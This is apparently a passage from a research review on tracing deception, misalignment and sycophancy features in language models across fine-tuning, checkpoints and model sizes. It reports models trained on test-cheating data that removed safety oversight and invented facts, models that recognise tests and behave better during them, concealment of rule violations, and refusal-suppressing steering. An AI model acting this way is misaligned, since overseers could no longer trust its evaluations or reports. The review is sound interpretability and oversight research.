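The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Several other features represent sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Monitoring a feature could therefore reveal a change before it appears in behaviour, at least when researchers already know which feature to monitor.

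In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues found a feature for deception itself. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as skipping or altering the tests meant to check the code. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it more often removed safety oversight, invented facts about events after its training data ended, and gave confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have, which the researchers call tool deception.

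One of the 100 features examined fires strongly on conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature raised the scores on all three tests, and only one other feature raised the tool deception score more. The toxic persona feature raised the other two scores but not the tool deception score, which suggests that general malice and tool deception have partly separate causes.

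This is better evidence than the manipulation features in the Llama–Qwen comparison, because the feature changed the model's behavior. But Wang and colleagues call the study preliminary, and since the feature also made the model invent more facts, it may represent a general tendency to make things up. The model also learned to cheat from examples written to teach cheating, so the study doesn't show how a model comes to deceive in ordinary training.

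These results seem to support persistence, since the features existed before the fine-tuning. However, an SAE trained only on the original model can represent only the features it learned there. If fine-tuning created a new direction for deception, the SAE would leave it in the reconstruction error or split it among old features. Delta-Crosscoder can learn new directions, and adding those it found to the original model also changed that model's behaviour. This shows that the original model's later layers respond to these directions, but its earlier layers may never have produced them.

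### Following features through Claude's training

Developers have started using these comparisons on models they release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in 2025, compares an early and a final snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic trained one SAE on a post-training snapshot, checked that it worked on other snapshots, and ranked the features whose average activation had changed most.

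On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the features that increased most represent fake, fictional or machine-generated content. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model increasingly represented such scenarios as artificial. This matters for deception research because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use.

Steering gave this interpretation some support. On 100 test prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and it said it recognised a test in over 80% of cases. Suppressing features and other directions related to tests or fiction made it say this less often, and suppressing some of them raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour. But in an earlier snapshot, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, so they explain a small part of it. According to Anthropic's June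 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

The Sonnet 4.5 comparison found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed. Anthropic cautions that the experiments were "far from airtight", and the method could easily miss such a feature. Averaging over every token hides a feature that fires on only a few crucial words, and many of the top-ranked features represented formatting. A deception feature might also have stayed at the same level if the model had already learned to deceive before the early snapshot.

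Anthropic repeated the analysis for later models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), it compared several post-training checkpoints and found no especially worrying patterns. Features for uncertainty, misinformation and factual accuracy became more active on tests of whether the model admits that it doesn't know an answer. This is consistent with the model becoming more honest, but a model also needs to represent what is accurate to lie well.

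Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview deals with concealment more directly. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and monitored features for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. According to *Overview*, a companion summary, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active when earlier versions of the model covered up rule violations. Because this strong model deceived without researchers implanting the behaviour, its features are much better candidates for study than those of a sleeper agent. But to test whether such features persist between weaker and stronger models, researchers would also need to find the corresponding features in a weaker model that deceives.

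### Similar results at different sizes

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's analysis on models of several sizes (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B). For each model, they compared a version trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with a version trained on good advice about the same subject, which cancels changes that come from the subject alone. In all four models, training on the harmful advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions). It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

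Some of the features also caused misalignment. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model, and a fifth of them produced misaligned answers when added to a model trained on good advice. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Random features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment in the three smaller models.

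The apparent persistence from 7 billion to 27 billion parameters passes only the easiest of the four tests, the shared label. Each model had its own SAE, and Vetter and colleagues matched features by their written descriptions, so a manipulation feature in Qwen and one in Gemma could respond to different things. The researchers also sorted the features by hand while looking for themes such as deception, and most of the top 200 features had no apparent connection to alignment.

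The differences between the models are also hard to attribute to size. Gemma 3 27B had the strongest feature, but Gemma 2 9B had three that produced misalignment in more than 30% of answers. Llama and Qwen had the fewest effective features. Model family or SAE quality could explain this pattern as well as size could. Minder and colleagues studied models from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the agent's grades mostly did not differ credibly between models. Narrow training can evidently leave readable traces in both small and large models, but those traces show what the training data was about, and researchers gave the models similar data.

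Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning isolates what that training added or strengthened. If the same fine-tuning strengthened a deception feature in both a small and a large model, that would show that the two respond similarly to the training, but not that they use the same mechanism when they lie without being trained to. The comparison could also hide the effect of scale. Suppose a large model lies better than a small one because it learned during pretraining to keep track of what the listener knows. It has that ability before and after fine-tuning, so the difference between the two versions would largely exclude it.

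## Can features be followed through the checkpoints of a training run?

Pretraining checkpoints cover a stage that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning largely misses. If researchers could follow a lie feature from a checkpoint that lies badly to one that lies well, they could test the persistence hypothesis within a single training run. Nobody appears to have published such a study. But researchers have followed grammatical features, a signal for truth, and directions for malice and sycophancy, and their results show how easily other changes can be mistaken for a change of mechanism.

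### Keeping hold of one feature

A crosscoder fitted to several checkpoints has one list of features for all of them, so researchers don't have to match features between checkpoints afterwards. Bayazit and colleagues fitted crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time, which took roughly 6 or 12 hours on one A100 GPU for models of a billion parameters. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders on a series of snapshots and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, with more complex ones emerging later. The drawback is again that all the checkpoints share one strength for each feature, so a single feature could not show that a model's response to lies had spread from instructed lies to spontaneous ones.

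Another strategy is to train an ordinary SAE on the first checkpoint, use its weights as the starting point for the next checkpoint's SAE, and continue to the last checkpoint. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, call this SAE-Track. Activations change little between nearby checkpoints, so each later SAE needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and every feature keeps its number. However, Xu and colleagues found that some features in Pythia-410M kept their number but changed in meaning, detecting one word at first and another word or a broader concept by the end. A researcher who found a deception feature at the final checkpoint would therefore have to check what it responded to earlier.

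The third strategy trains a separate SAE at each checkpoint and matches features by when they fire. *Features have life history. And we should care* runs every checkpoint on the same 20,000 tokens and correlates each feature's activations with those of every feature at the next checkpoint. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and rejects any pair whose correlation is below 0.5. A feature with no match at the previous checkpoint counts as born, and one with no match at the next counts as dead. This works even if the coordinates rotate between checkpoints, because the matching doesn't use feature directions.

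The matching rule is fairly loose, since two features with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. A bigger problem for research on deception is that a feature is included only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the sample, or 100 of the 20,000 tokens. A lie feature would probably fire less often than that unless the sample contained many lies.

### When a feature starts to matter

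A feature can be present at a checkpoint without affecting the model's answers. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measure its causal contribution at each checkpoint. They use sentence openings with one right and one wrong continuation, such as "The octopi", which should continue with "have" and not "has". For each opening, they compute how strongly the model prefers the wrong word:

*m* = log *p*(wrong) − log *p*(right)

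A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the rise in *m* when they set the feature to zero. A large positive value means that the model needs the feature to get the answer right. To avoid removing thousands of features one at a time, they estimate the effect from gradients. A feature's relative indirect effect (RelIE) at checkpoint *c* is that checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE(*c*) = |IE(*c*)| / Σ |IE(*c*′)|

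where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. If removing a feature raises *m* by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, its scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. These are some of the features that mattered for subject–verb agreement in Pythia:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
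|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular word pieces gave way to detectors for grammatical classes. OLMo showed the same trend over a longer period. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, separate detectors for each language tended to merge into shared ones. Pythia's accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but new features kept becoming important after that. Two checkpoints that lie equally well could therefore do so with partly different features.

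RelIE also predicted the effect of removing features better than relative decoder norm did in most comparisons. The gap was largest when comparing Pythia's checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, where the rank correlation on one agreement test was 0.93 for RelIE and 0.32 for the decoder norm. In a few OLMo comparisons, the decoder norm did slightly better. The test somewhat favored RelIE, because RelIE is itself an estimate of the effect of removal. The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which can distort decoder norms.

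Researchers could apply RelIE to lying by comparing the probabilities of a true and a false answer to a prompt that gives the model an incentive to lie. They would need to keep the signs of the effects, because RelIE uses absolute values. Without the signs, a feature that promotes the lie at one checkpoint and the truth at another would appear to play the same role at both.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

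*Features have life history* applied its matching method to Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. The rate of feature births fell about 40-fold in the first 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of training, and about another tenfold over the rest. The timing of the early drop is uncertain because the study used no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. A burst of new features right after step 0 is expected, since the network is untrained at that point.

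The study then selected the features that stayed matched through at least four of the six later checkpoints, 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Most had appeared by step 1,000. Their firing patterns at that step already correlated strongly with the final ones, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones and kept changing for most of training. The firing patterns are stable partly because the study selected features with stable matches. It is surprising that the directions moved so far while the features kept firing on much the same tokens.

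Comparing directions alone would be misleading, because a feature can change direction during training and keep the same function. Suppose a lie feature points along (1, 0) at an early checkpoint, and later layers read it by taking the dot product with (1, 0). By the end of training, both the feature and the vector that reads it point along (0, 1). If a lie activates the feature with a strength of 3, the dot product is 3 at both checkpoints. But the cosine similarity between the two feature directions is 0, so a researcher who compared only directions would mistake the later feature for a new one.

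The early direction would still be useless in the late model, where the reading would be 3 × (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0. *Features have life history* reports a similar result. Giving the 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M their decoder directions from step 1,000 raised the model's prediction loss by 0.96, compared with 0.90 for removing the features. In Pythia-410M, the increases were 0.61 and 0.52. A steering vector or probe from an early checkpoint could fail in the same way even if the mechanism had persisted.

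Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, give a more general account of when rotation matters, which they tested on a toy model and used to analyse an image classifier. Rotation does no harm if later layers adjust to it and the feature doesn't turn towards other features. They measure how much room a feature with vector *φᵢ* has to itself by its capacity:

*Cᵢ* = (*φᵢ*·*φᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*φᵢ*·*φⱼ*)²

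The sum includes the feature itself, so *Cᵢ* is 1 when the feature is orthogonal to all others. If it turns until its cosine with one other feature of equal length is 0.6, its capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74, and later layers receive a noisier signal. Third, the feature may keep its capacity but later layers stop reading it correctly, so the model still has the information but no longer uses it properly.

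Some of the turning in feature directions may also come from a rotation of the whole activation space, like the one McCann found in Pythia-70m. *Features have life history* compares directions without first aligning the checkpoints' activation spaces, so it probably overstates how much individual features moved relative to one another.

The persistent features are unlikely to include one for deception. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 persistent features responded mainly to broken characters and other fragments of text. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32, which included features for words such as "although" and "however", had no measurable effect. A lie feature would also normally be narrow, and narrow features seldom lasted. Among features present at step 1,000, only 0.6% of the quarter with the narrowest firing patterns survived to the end, compared with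 43% of the broadest quarter.

Features can vanish because the whole layer changes. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. Training the SAE on ten times as much data hardly changed the count at the final checkpoint. Activations in that layer had collapsed into a few dimensions, which did not happen in the last layer tested in Pythia-410M. If a lie feature had disappeared along with the rest, its loss would have been weak evidence about deception.

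### Malice and sycophancy

A direction can also keep its effect even after rotating a long way during training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built persona vectors at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. One of their four traits was "evil", which includes manipulating people through deception. Partly trained models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character with the trait and had the model continue the story. They kept only the coherent continuations that showed the trait. From the average activation on these, they subtracted the average on continuations about a character with the opposite trait.

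The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, yet they still made the finished chat model more evil or sycophantic. The researchers found a similar pattern in Apertus-8B. This is good evidence that a direction from a very weak checkpoint can have the same kind of effect in a much stronger one.

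The steering result is compatible with the Pythia results. A cosine of 0.3 is low but far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, and steering needs only a partial overlap with a direction that later layers respond to. However, the evil vector covers cruelty as well as lying, and steering with it doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it deceives without being steered.

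Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed the behaviour itself through 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Each test gives the model a short moral story, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict for it, "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees, and the model gives a second verdict. To isolate the effect of pressure, the researchers take how often the model changes its verdict after disagreement and subtract how often it does so after a neutral remark. This matters because OLMo-3 7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

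In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of a disagreeing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when instruction data entered the training mix. One K2-Horizon model deferred to users from its first available checkpoint, while Apertus 8B deferred much less until its developers fine-tuned it on example conversations.

For most models, the particular questions on which the model gives in to pressure are settled later in training. Huang and Cai tested how well each checkpoint predicts this pattern in the finished model, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. A score of 0 means the checkpoint adds nothing, and 1 means a perfect prediction. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15. The checkpoint after fine-tuning on example conversations scored 0.53, and the one after preference training, which rewards the answers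 that judges prefer, scored 0.92. Models with the same base but different later training often gave in on different questions.

Together, the two studies suggest that a direction for sycophancy can form early and that later training does much to determine when the model acts on it. Deception might develop in the same way. If so, a lie direction that persisted from pretraining would be a poor predictor of when the finished model lies.

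### Checkpoints that switch back and forth

Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one is less informative if the model's behavior suddenly reverses in between, as *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found. In one test, OLMo3-32B was given a few sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. The model got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

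Another test, closer to deception, gives the model claims that are obviously true or false, each correctly labelled, and then asks about surprising truths and common misconceptions. One surprising truth is that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Neighbouring checkpoints switched between judging claims by whether they are true and by whether they sound true, a quality Wen and colleagues call truthiness. They studied OLMo3 and Apertus and report such reversals across models and tests.

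Noise does not fully explain the reversals. One further training step hardly changed the answers, and averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Larger models generalised more often but still showed reversals on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which dominates. They tested only behaviour, so it is unknown whether the model loses its representation of truth at a bad checkpoint or merely stops using it.

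A researcher who compares only one early and one late checkpoint could easily mistake such a swing for a lasting change in how the model represents lies. Using several neighbouring checkpoints at each stage would reduce this risk. The choice of checkpoint also matters for model organisms. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code made some of OLMo3's pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly less so, which means two organisms built from different checkpoints could differ for reasons unrelated to ability.

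### Truth and lies through training

The closest published work to following a lie feature through pretraining is *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which studies how models come to represent truth. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text would represent truth because false statements tend to occur together. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Detecting one false claim therefore helps a model predict the next one.

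Ravfogel and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained on artificial facts, almost all of them stated correctly. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear signal for truth appeared only after about 7,500. An analysis of a simplified version suggests that the model retrieves the answer it remembers and combines it with the answer in the text. If the two match, they partly cancel, and a later normalisation step turns the difference in size into a direction that a linear probe can read. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation plays this role in Pythia-6.9B, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers.

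The available evidence on lies comes from preference training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared a lie probe trained on the original model's activations with one retrained on the preference-trained model's activations. The two probes gave the same rate of undetected deception, within error, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

This suggests that the training did not remove whatever the probes detect, but they may not detect deception in general. More than 90% of the deceptive replies in the study's test set came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive. The study's detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.90 on these instructed lies and between 0.53 and 0.72 on the rest, which were spontaneous. Both probes could also be detecting differences visible in the text, as could be the case with Al Zami and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

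### The floor problem

A model cannot lie about a fact it doesn't know. If researchers find no lie feature at an early checkpoint, the model may lack the mechanism, or it may not know enough to use it. The result would support the change hypothesis only if the mechanism were missing.

Ravfogel and colleagues' measurements on Pythia-6.9B show how serious this is. At each of 15 checkpoints, they gave the model groups of four factual statements, with the first three either all true or all false. They recorded how often the model completed the last fact correctly and trained a new probe to tell the two kinds of context apart. The last column below roughly estimates the probe's AUROC if the truth signal never improved. It assumes that the probe always scores 0.88 on facts the model can recall (a value chosen to fit the data) and guesses on the rest. The expected AUROC is then 0.5 + 0.38 × the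 share recalled.

| Training step | Facts recalled | Truth probe (AUROC) | Expected from recall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last two columns are close, so the probe's improvement could come almost entirely from the model learning more facts. Ravfogel and colleagues interpret it as a slower second phase in which the model's use of truth keeps developing. The extra uncertainty that a false context causes also kept growing late in training, which gives their interpretation some support. A lie probe's results would be ambiguous in the same way, because its accuracy could rise steadily from one checkpoint to the next while the mechanism for lying stayed the same.

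Retraining the probe at every checkpoint also means this experiment passes only the shared-label test. It doesn't show whether the truth direction from step 20,000 would still work at step 143,000.

A checkpoint's hidden states may also contain information that its output does not show. A language model turns its last hidden state into word probabilities with an output matrix, which has one row per token and also changes during training. *Learning to Read Out* gives the example of "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training. The hidden state from that step produces "is" when combined with the matrix from the same step, but the correct "are" when combined with the matrix from the end of training.

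The study tracks this matrix by fitting one dictionary to its rows at 32 checkpoints. Unlike the crosscoders described so far, this dictionary uses the model's weights and needs no activations. Each feature has a separate direction at every checkpoint, and a threshold lets it switch on or off for a given token as training proceeds. In three Pythia models, the matrix reorganised between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In the two larger models, probes could detect from the hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it.

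The researchers also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. Faster learning closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The first checkpoint that produces a lie may therefore show when the output matrix caught up, rather than when the mechanism formed. The dictionary could not show which of these happened, because it covers only the output weights and would miss a lie feature in the middle layers.

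The floor also affects small, fully trained models. A model with 160 million parameters may never know enough, or follow a conversation well enough, to lie in a recognisable way. Persona vectors have a similar limit. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract them only once a checkpoint wrote coherent text, and they note that the traits may have formed earlier. Bayazit and colleagues found features from very early checkpoints harder to interpret.

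Researchers can reduce the problem by testing only facts that every checkpoint in the comparison recalls, and by checking that the same method finds a feature the early checkpoint must have, such as one for plural subjects. A missing lie feature would then be better evidence for the change hypothesis. But restricting the facts this way favours common, easy ones, and it controls only for differences in what the checkpoints know about the world. Lying well also takes some grasp of what the listener knows and will believe, which an early checkpoint may lack whatever questions researchers choose.

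## Does a deception probe built on one model work on another?

If a lie probe trained on a weak model still detects lies after researchers translate it into a strong model's activation space, that is better evidence than two separately trained probes that a deception-related mechanism persists across models. Translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment keep most of their accuracy across model families, and one steering direction worked in a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as the one it came from. The only direct test for deception appears to be a small study of three models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have transferred a lie probe from a small model to a much larger one.

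### Fitting a map between two models

The usual way to translate between two models is to fit a linear map. Researchers run models A and B on the same neutral text, such as sentences from Wikipedia, and record an activation from each model at the end of every sentence. These activations correspond even if the models' tokenizers differ. The researchers then fit a matrix *M* and an offset *b* that predict B's activations from A's, and a second pair, *N* and *c*, for the opposite direction:

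*h*ᴮ ≈ *M* *h*ᴬ + *b*, *h*ᴬ ≈ *N* *h*ᴮ + *c*

If the models have different widths, *M* is not square and has no inverse, so *N* must be fitted separately. A common method is ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries in the matrix. The fit uses no labels, so the map can't learn which texts are lies.

An orthogonal Procrustes map is more restricted because it can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. It therefore preserves lengths and angles in the dimensions it keeps. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used such maps to transfer a catalogue of labelled features from one model to others.

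### Why probes and steering directions translate differently

Steering moves A's activation from *h* to *h* + *δ*, so its translation moves from *Mh* + *b* to *M*(*h* + *δ*) + *b*. The offset cancels, so the steering direction for B is

*δ*ᴮ = *M* *δ*ᴬ

To use A's probe *w* on B, researchers estimate the corresponding activation in A and score that:

*w*·(*N* *h*ᴮ + *c*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*h*ᴮ + *w*·*c*

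The probe for B is therefore *N*ᵀ*w*, where *N*ᵀ is the reverse map with its rows and columns swapped. The constant *w*·*c* adds the same amount to every score, which can change which scores pass a fixed threshold but doesn't change the AUROC.

Suppose B's coordinates are the same as A's, except that the second is three times as large. The steering direction (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 3) in B, because a push of 1 along A's second coordinate corresponds to a push of 3 along B's. The probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 1/3), because its second weight must be divided by three to give the same score.

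| Activation in A | Same activation in B | Score in A with (1, 1) | Score in B with (1, 1/3) | Score in B with (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (5, 3) | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| (2, 3) | (2, 9) | 5 | 5 | 29 |

The last column shows the result of translating the probe as if it were a steering direction. The ranking reverses, so a good probe appears to perform worse than chance. This can't happen with a Procrustes map, because the reverse map is the transpose of the forward one, and the rules for translating probes and steering directions therefore give the same vector.

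Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Truthfulness probes translated into Gemma by the probe rule kept 88% or 89% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with 10% under the steering rule. Gemma's truthfulness steering direction, translated into Llama, had 62% of the effect of Llama's own direction under the steering rule, but pushed Llama slightly the wrong way under the probe rule.

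### Similarities to shared anchors

Relative representations let researchers apply a probe from one model to another without fitting a map between the models' activations. Researchers choose a set of anchor prompts, run them through both models, and describe every other activation by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation in the same model. With 48 anchors, any activation in either model becomes a list of 48 numbers, so a probe trained on model A's lists can score model B's.

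These lists stay the same if one space is a rotated or evenly rescaled copy of the other, but not if only one coordinate is stretched. In the example above, the anchor (1, 0) and the activation (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in A. In B the activation is (1, 3), and the similarity falls to 0.32. A ridge map could correct for the stretch.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun compared Procrustes maps with relative representations on six models from four families. Across four tasks, Procrustes maps beat relative representations built from all layers by 0.11 or 0.19 AUROC, depending on the type of probe. The gap was wider on a test of detecting prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions), where the examples differed from the training data. Relative representations from a single layer scored 0.43, below chance, because the test prompts lay far from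 the anchors on average and some rankings flipped. Subtracting the anchors' average activation beforehand raised the score to 0.61, compared with 0.85 for Procrustes. A lie probe's rankings could flip in the same way without any change in how the models represent lies.

### Truthfulness, sentiment and sycophancy

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts and translated directions between all six ordered pairs of their three models. The table compares each translated direction with the target model's own. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a translated probe that keeps 85% of the AUROC above chance scores 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.46 = 0.89. For steering, they chose strengths that changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

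| Concept | Above-chance probe performance kept | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of answers | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Whether the model can answer a question | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept. But nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set before the experiment (80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak sharing), mostly because the steering effect fell between the two. Of the other three, two shared both the probe and the steering direction, and one shared only the probe.

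The gap between probing and steering may be smaller than it looks, because AUROC barely falls when a very good probe gets slightly worse. On a scale that measures how far apart the two classes lie, the translated probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation and beat steering in nine of 12 cases. The maps predicted activations much less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral text, so they may account for part of the steering loss. Only three models were tested, so one unusual model would affect many of the pairs.

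Gemma was that unusual model. Sentiment directions translated into it from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own steering direction, but they had about 70% of that direction's effect. As with checkpoints, comparing only the directions would have been misleading.

Alpman and Altun give a reason why more accurate maps don't necessarily transfer probes better. Ridge regression and neural networks predicted activations on neutral text more accurately than rotations did, but the probes they transferred performed worse. About a fifth of the truthfulness probe's squared length lay outside the quarter of directions that contained about 97% of the variance in neutral text. Fitting ridge regression to reduce error on neutral text shrank the least variable quarter of directions about seven times as strongly as the most variable quarter. Neutral text contains few lies, so a map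 fitted to it could easily shrink a lie direction too.

Fitting the rotation on unlabelled questions like those in the truthfulness test raised AUROC by about 0.05, to 0.86, although the questions' shared template may account for some of the gain. Averaging probes from several model families also closed roughly 40% of the remaining gap on most tasks.

The probe that works best on its own model may work poorly when translated to another. With one lightly regularised probe for truthfulness, more training examples raised AUROC on the source model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on other models from 0.72 to 0.62, because the probe had learned directions specific to the source. The simple difference between the average activations of the two classes transferred best on all four main tasks. However, this mean difference isn't a good choice for every model. In the Gemma model that Sadeghi and Becker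 studied, the mean difference for truthfulness steered the model well, but its AUROC was only 0.60 on that same model, so it had little predictive power to transfer.

Alpman and Altun's most important result for deception research is that probes for properties of the prompt transferred better than probes for sycophancy, which had to predict whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. Mean-difference probes for prompt properties, such as whether the prompt is unsafe, kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance. For sycophancy, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 with a logistic-regression probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 with a mean-difference probe.

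The models often gave in to the user on different questions, which explains part of the drop. On prompts where the user disagreed with every model's usual answer, two models' labels agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). This disagreement caused nearly all of the mean-difference probe's loss on those prompts. Over all 300 prompts, though, about two-thirds of the loss came from the probe's direction itself. A lie probe built on a weak model may likewise fail on a strong one simply because the two models lie on different occasions.

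Models can also carry similar information in different components. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), researchers scored individual attention heads by how well they track whether an answer is true to the supplied context. The scores transferred well between models in the same family, but the correlation between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B was only 0.31, even after the researchers rotated one model's probes to match the other's. That is a much weaker match than Sadeghi and Becker found in the residual stream, where it doesn't matter which head supplied the information.

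### From small models to large ones

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, studied pairs of different-sized models from the same family. They trained maps in both directions between the two models' activation spaces, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They then mapped activations from Pythia-160m into Pythia-70m's space and applied a probe trained on Pythia-70m. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the probe was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160m.

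Steering was less reliable. Directions that make a model reply in another language transferred between Gemma-2 2B and 9B either almost fully or hardly at all, depending on the language, and common languages did better. In GPT-2, individual features for structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred consistently, while features for meaning also tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A lie feature is probably closer to a feature for meaning, so a good average over many features would be weak evidence that it transfers.

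Chen and colleagues also measured how much a small model's activations leave out. When they mapped Gemma-2 2B's activations up to the 9B model and ran the rest of the computation there, the 9B model's prediction loss rose from 2.36, its loss when run alone, to 3.28. Mapping down from 9B to 2B raised the 2B model's loss far less, from 2.52 to 2.73. A probe translated from the small model to the large one has a similar limitation, because it responds only to the part of the large model's activation that predicts the small model's. It will normally miss any step that the large model has added to its lying, so good transfer doesn't rule out an added step.

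Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data have activation spaces related by a linear map plus an offset. In Gemma-2 9B, a refusal-suppressing direction from the 2B model worked about as well as one from the 9B model itself. The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions about behaviour, including one about whether the model would pursue its goals in secret. On most tasks, scores from steering with the small model's directions correlated highly with scores from steering with the large model's own directions.

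This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Both sets of scores come from the same 9B model answering the same questions, so they would correlate even if neither direction had much effect. The researchers' formula also adds the map's offset to each steering direction, which adds the same push whatever the behaviour, although the offset cancels in the derivation above. They note that a concurrent study, which mainly used a nonlinear map, reported mixed or negative results for linear maps.

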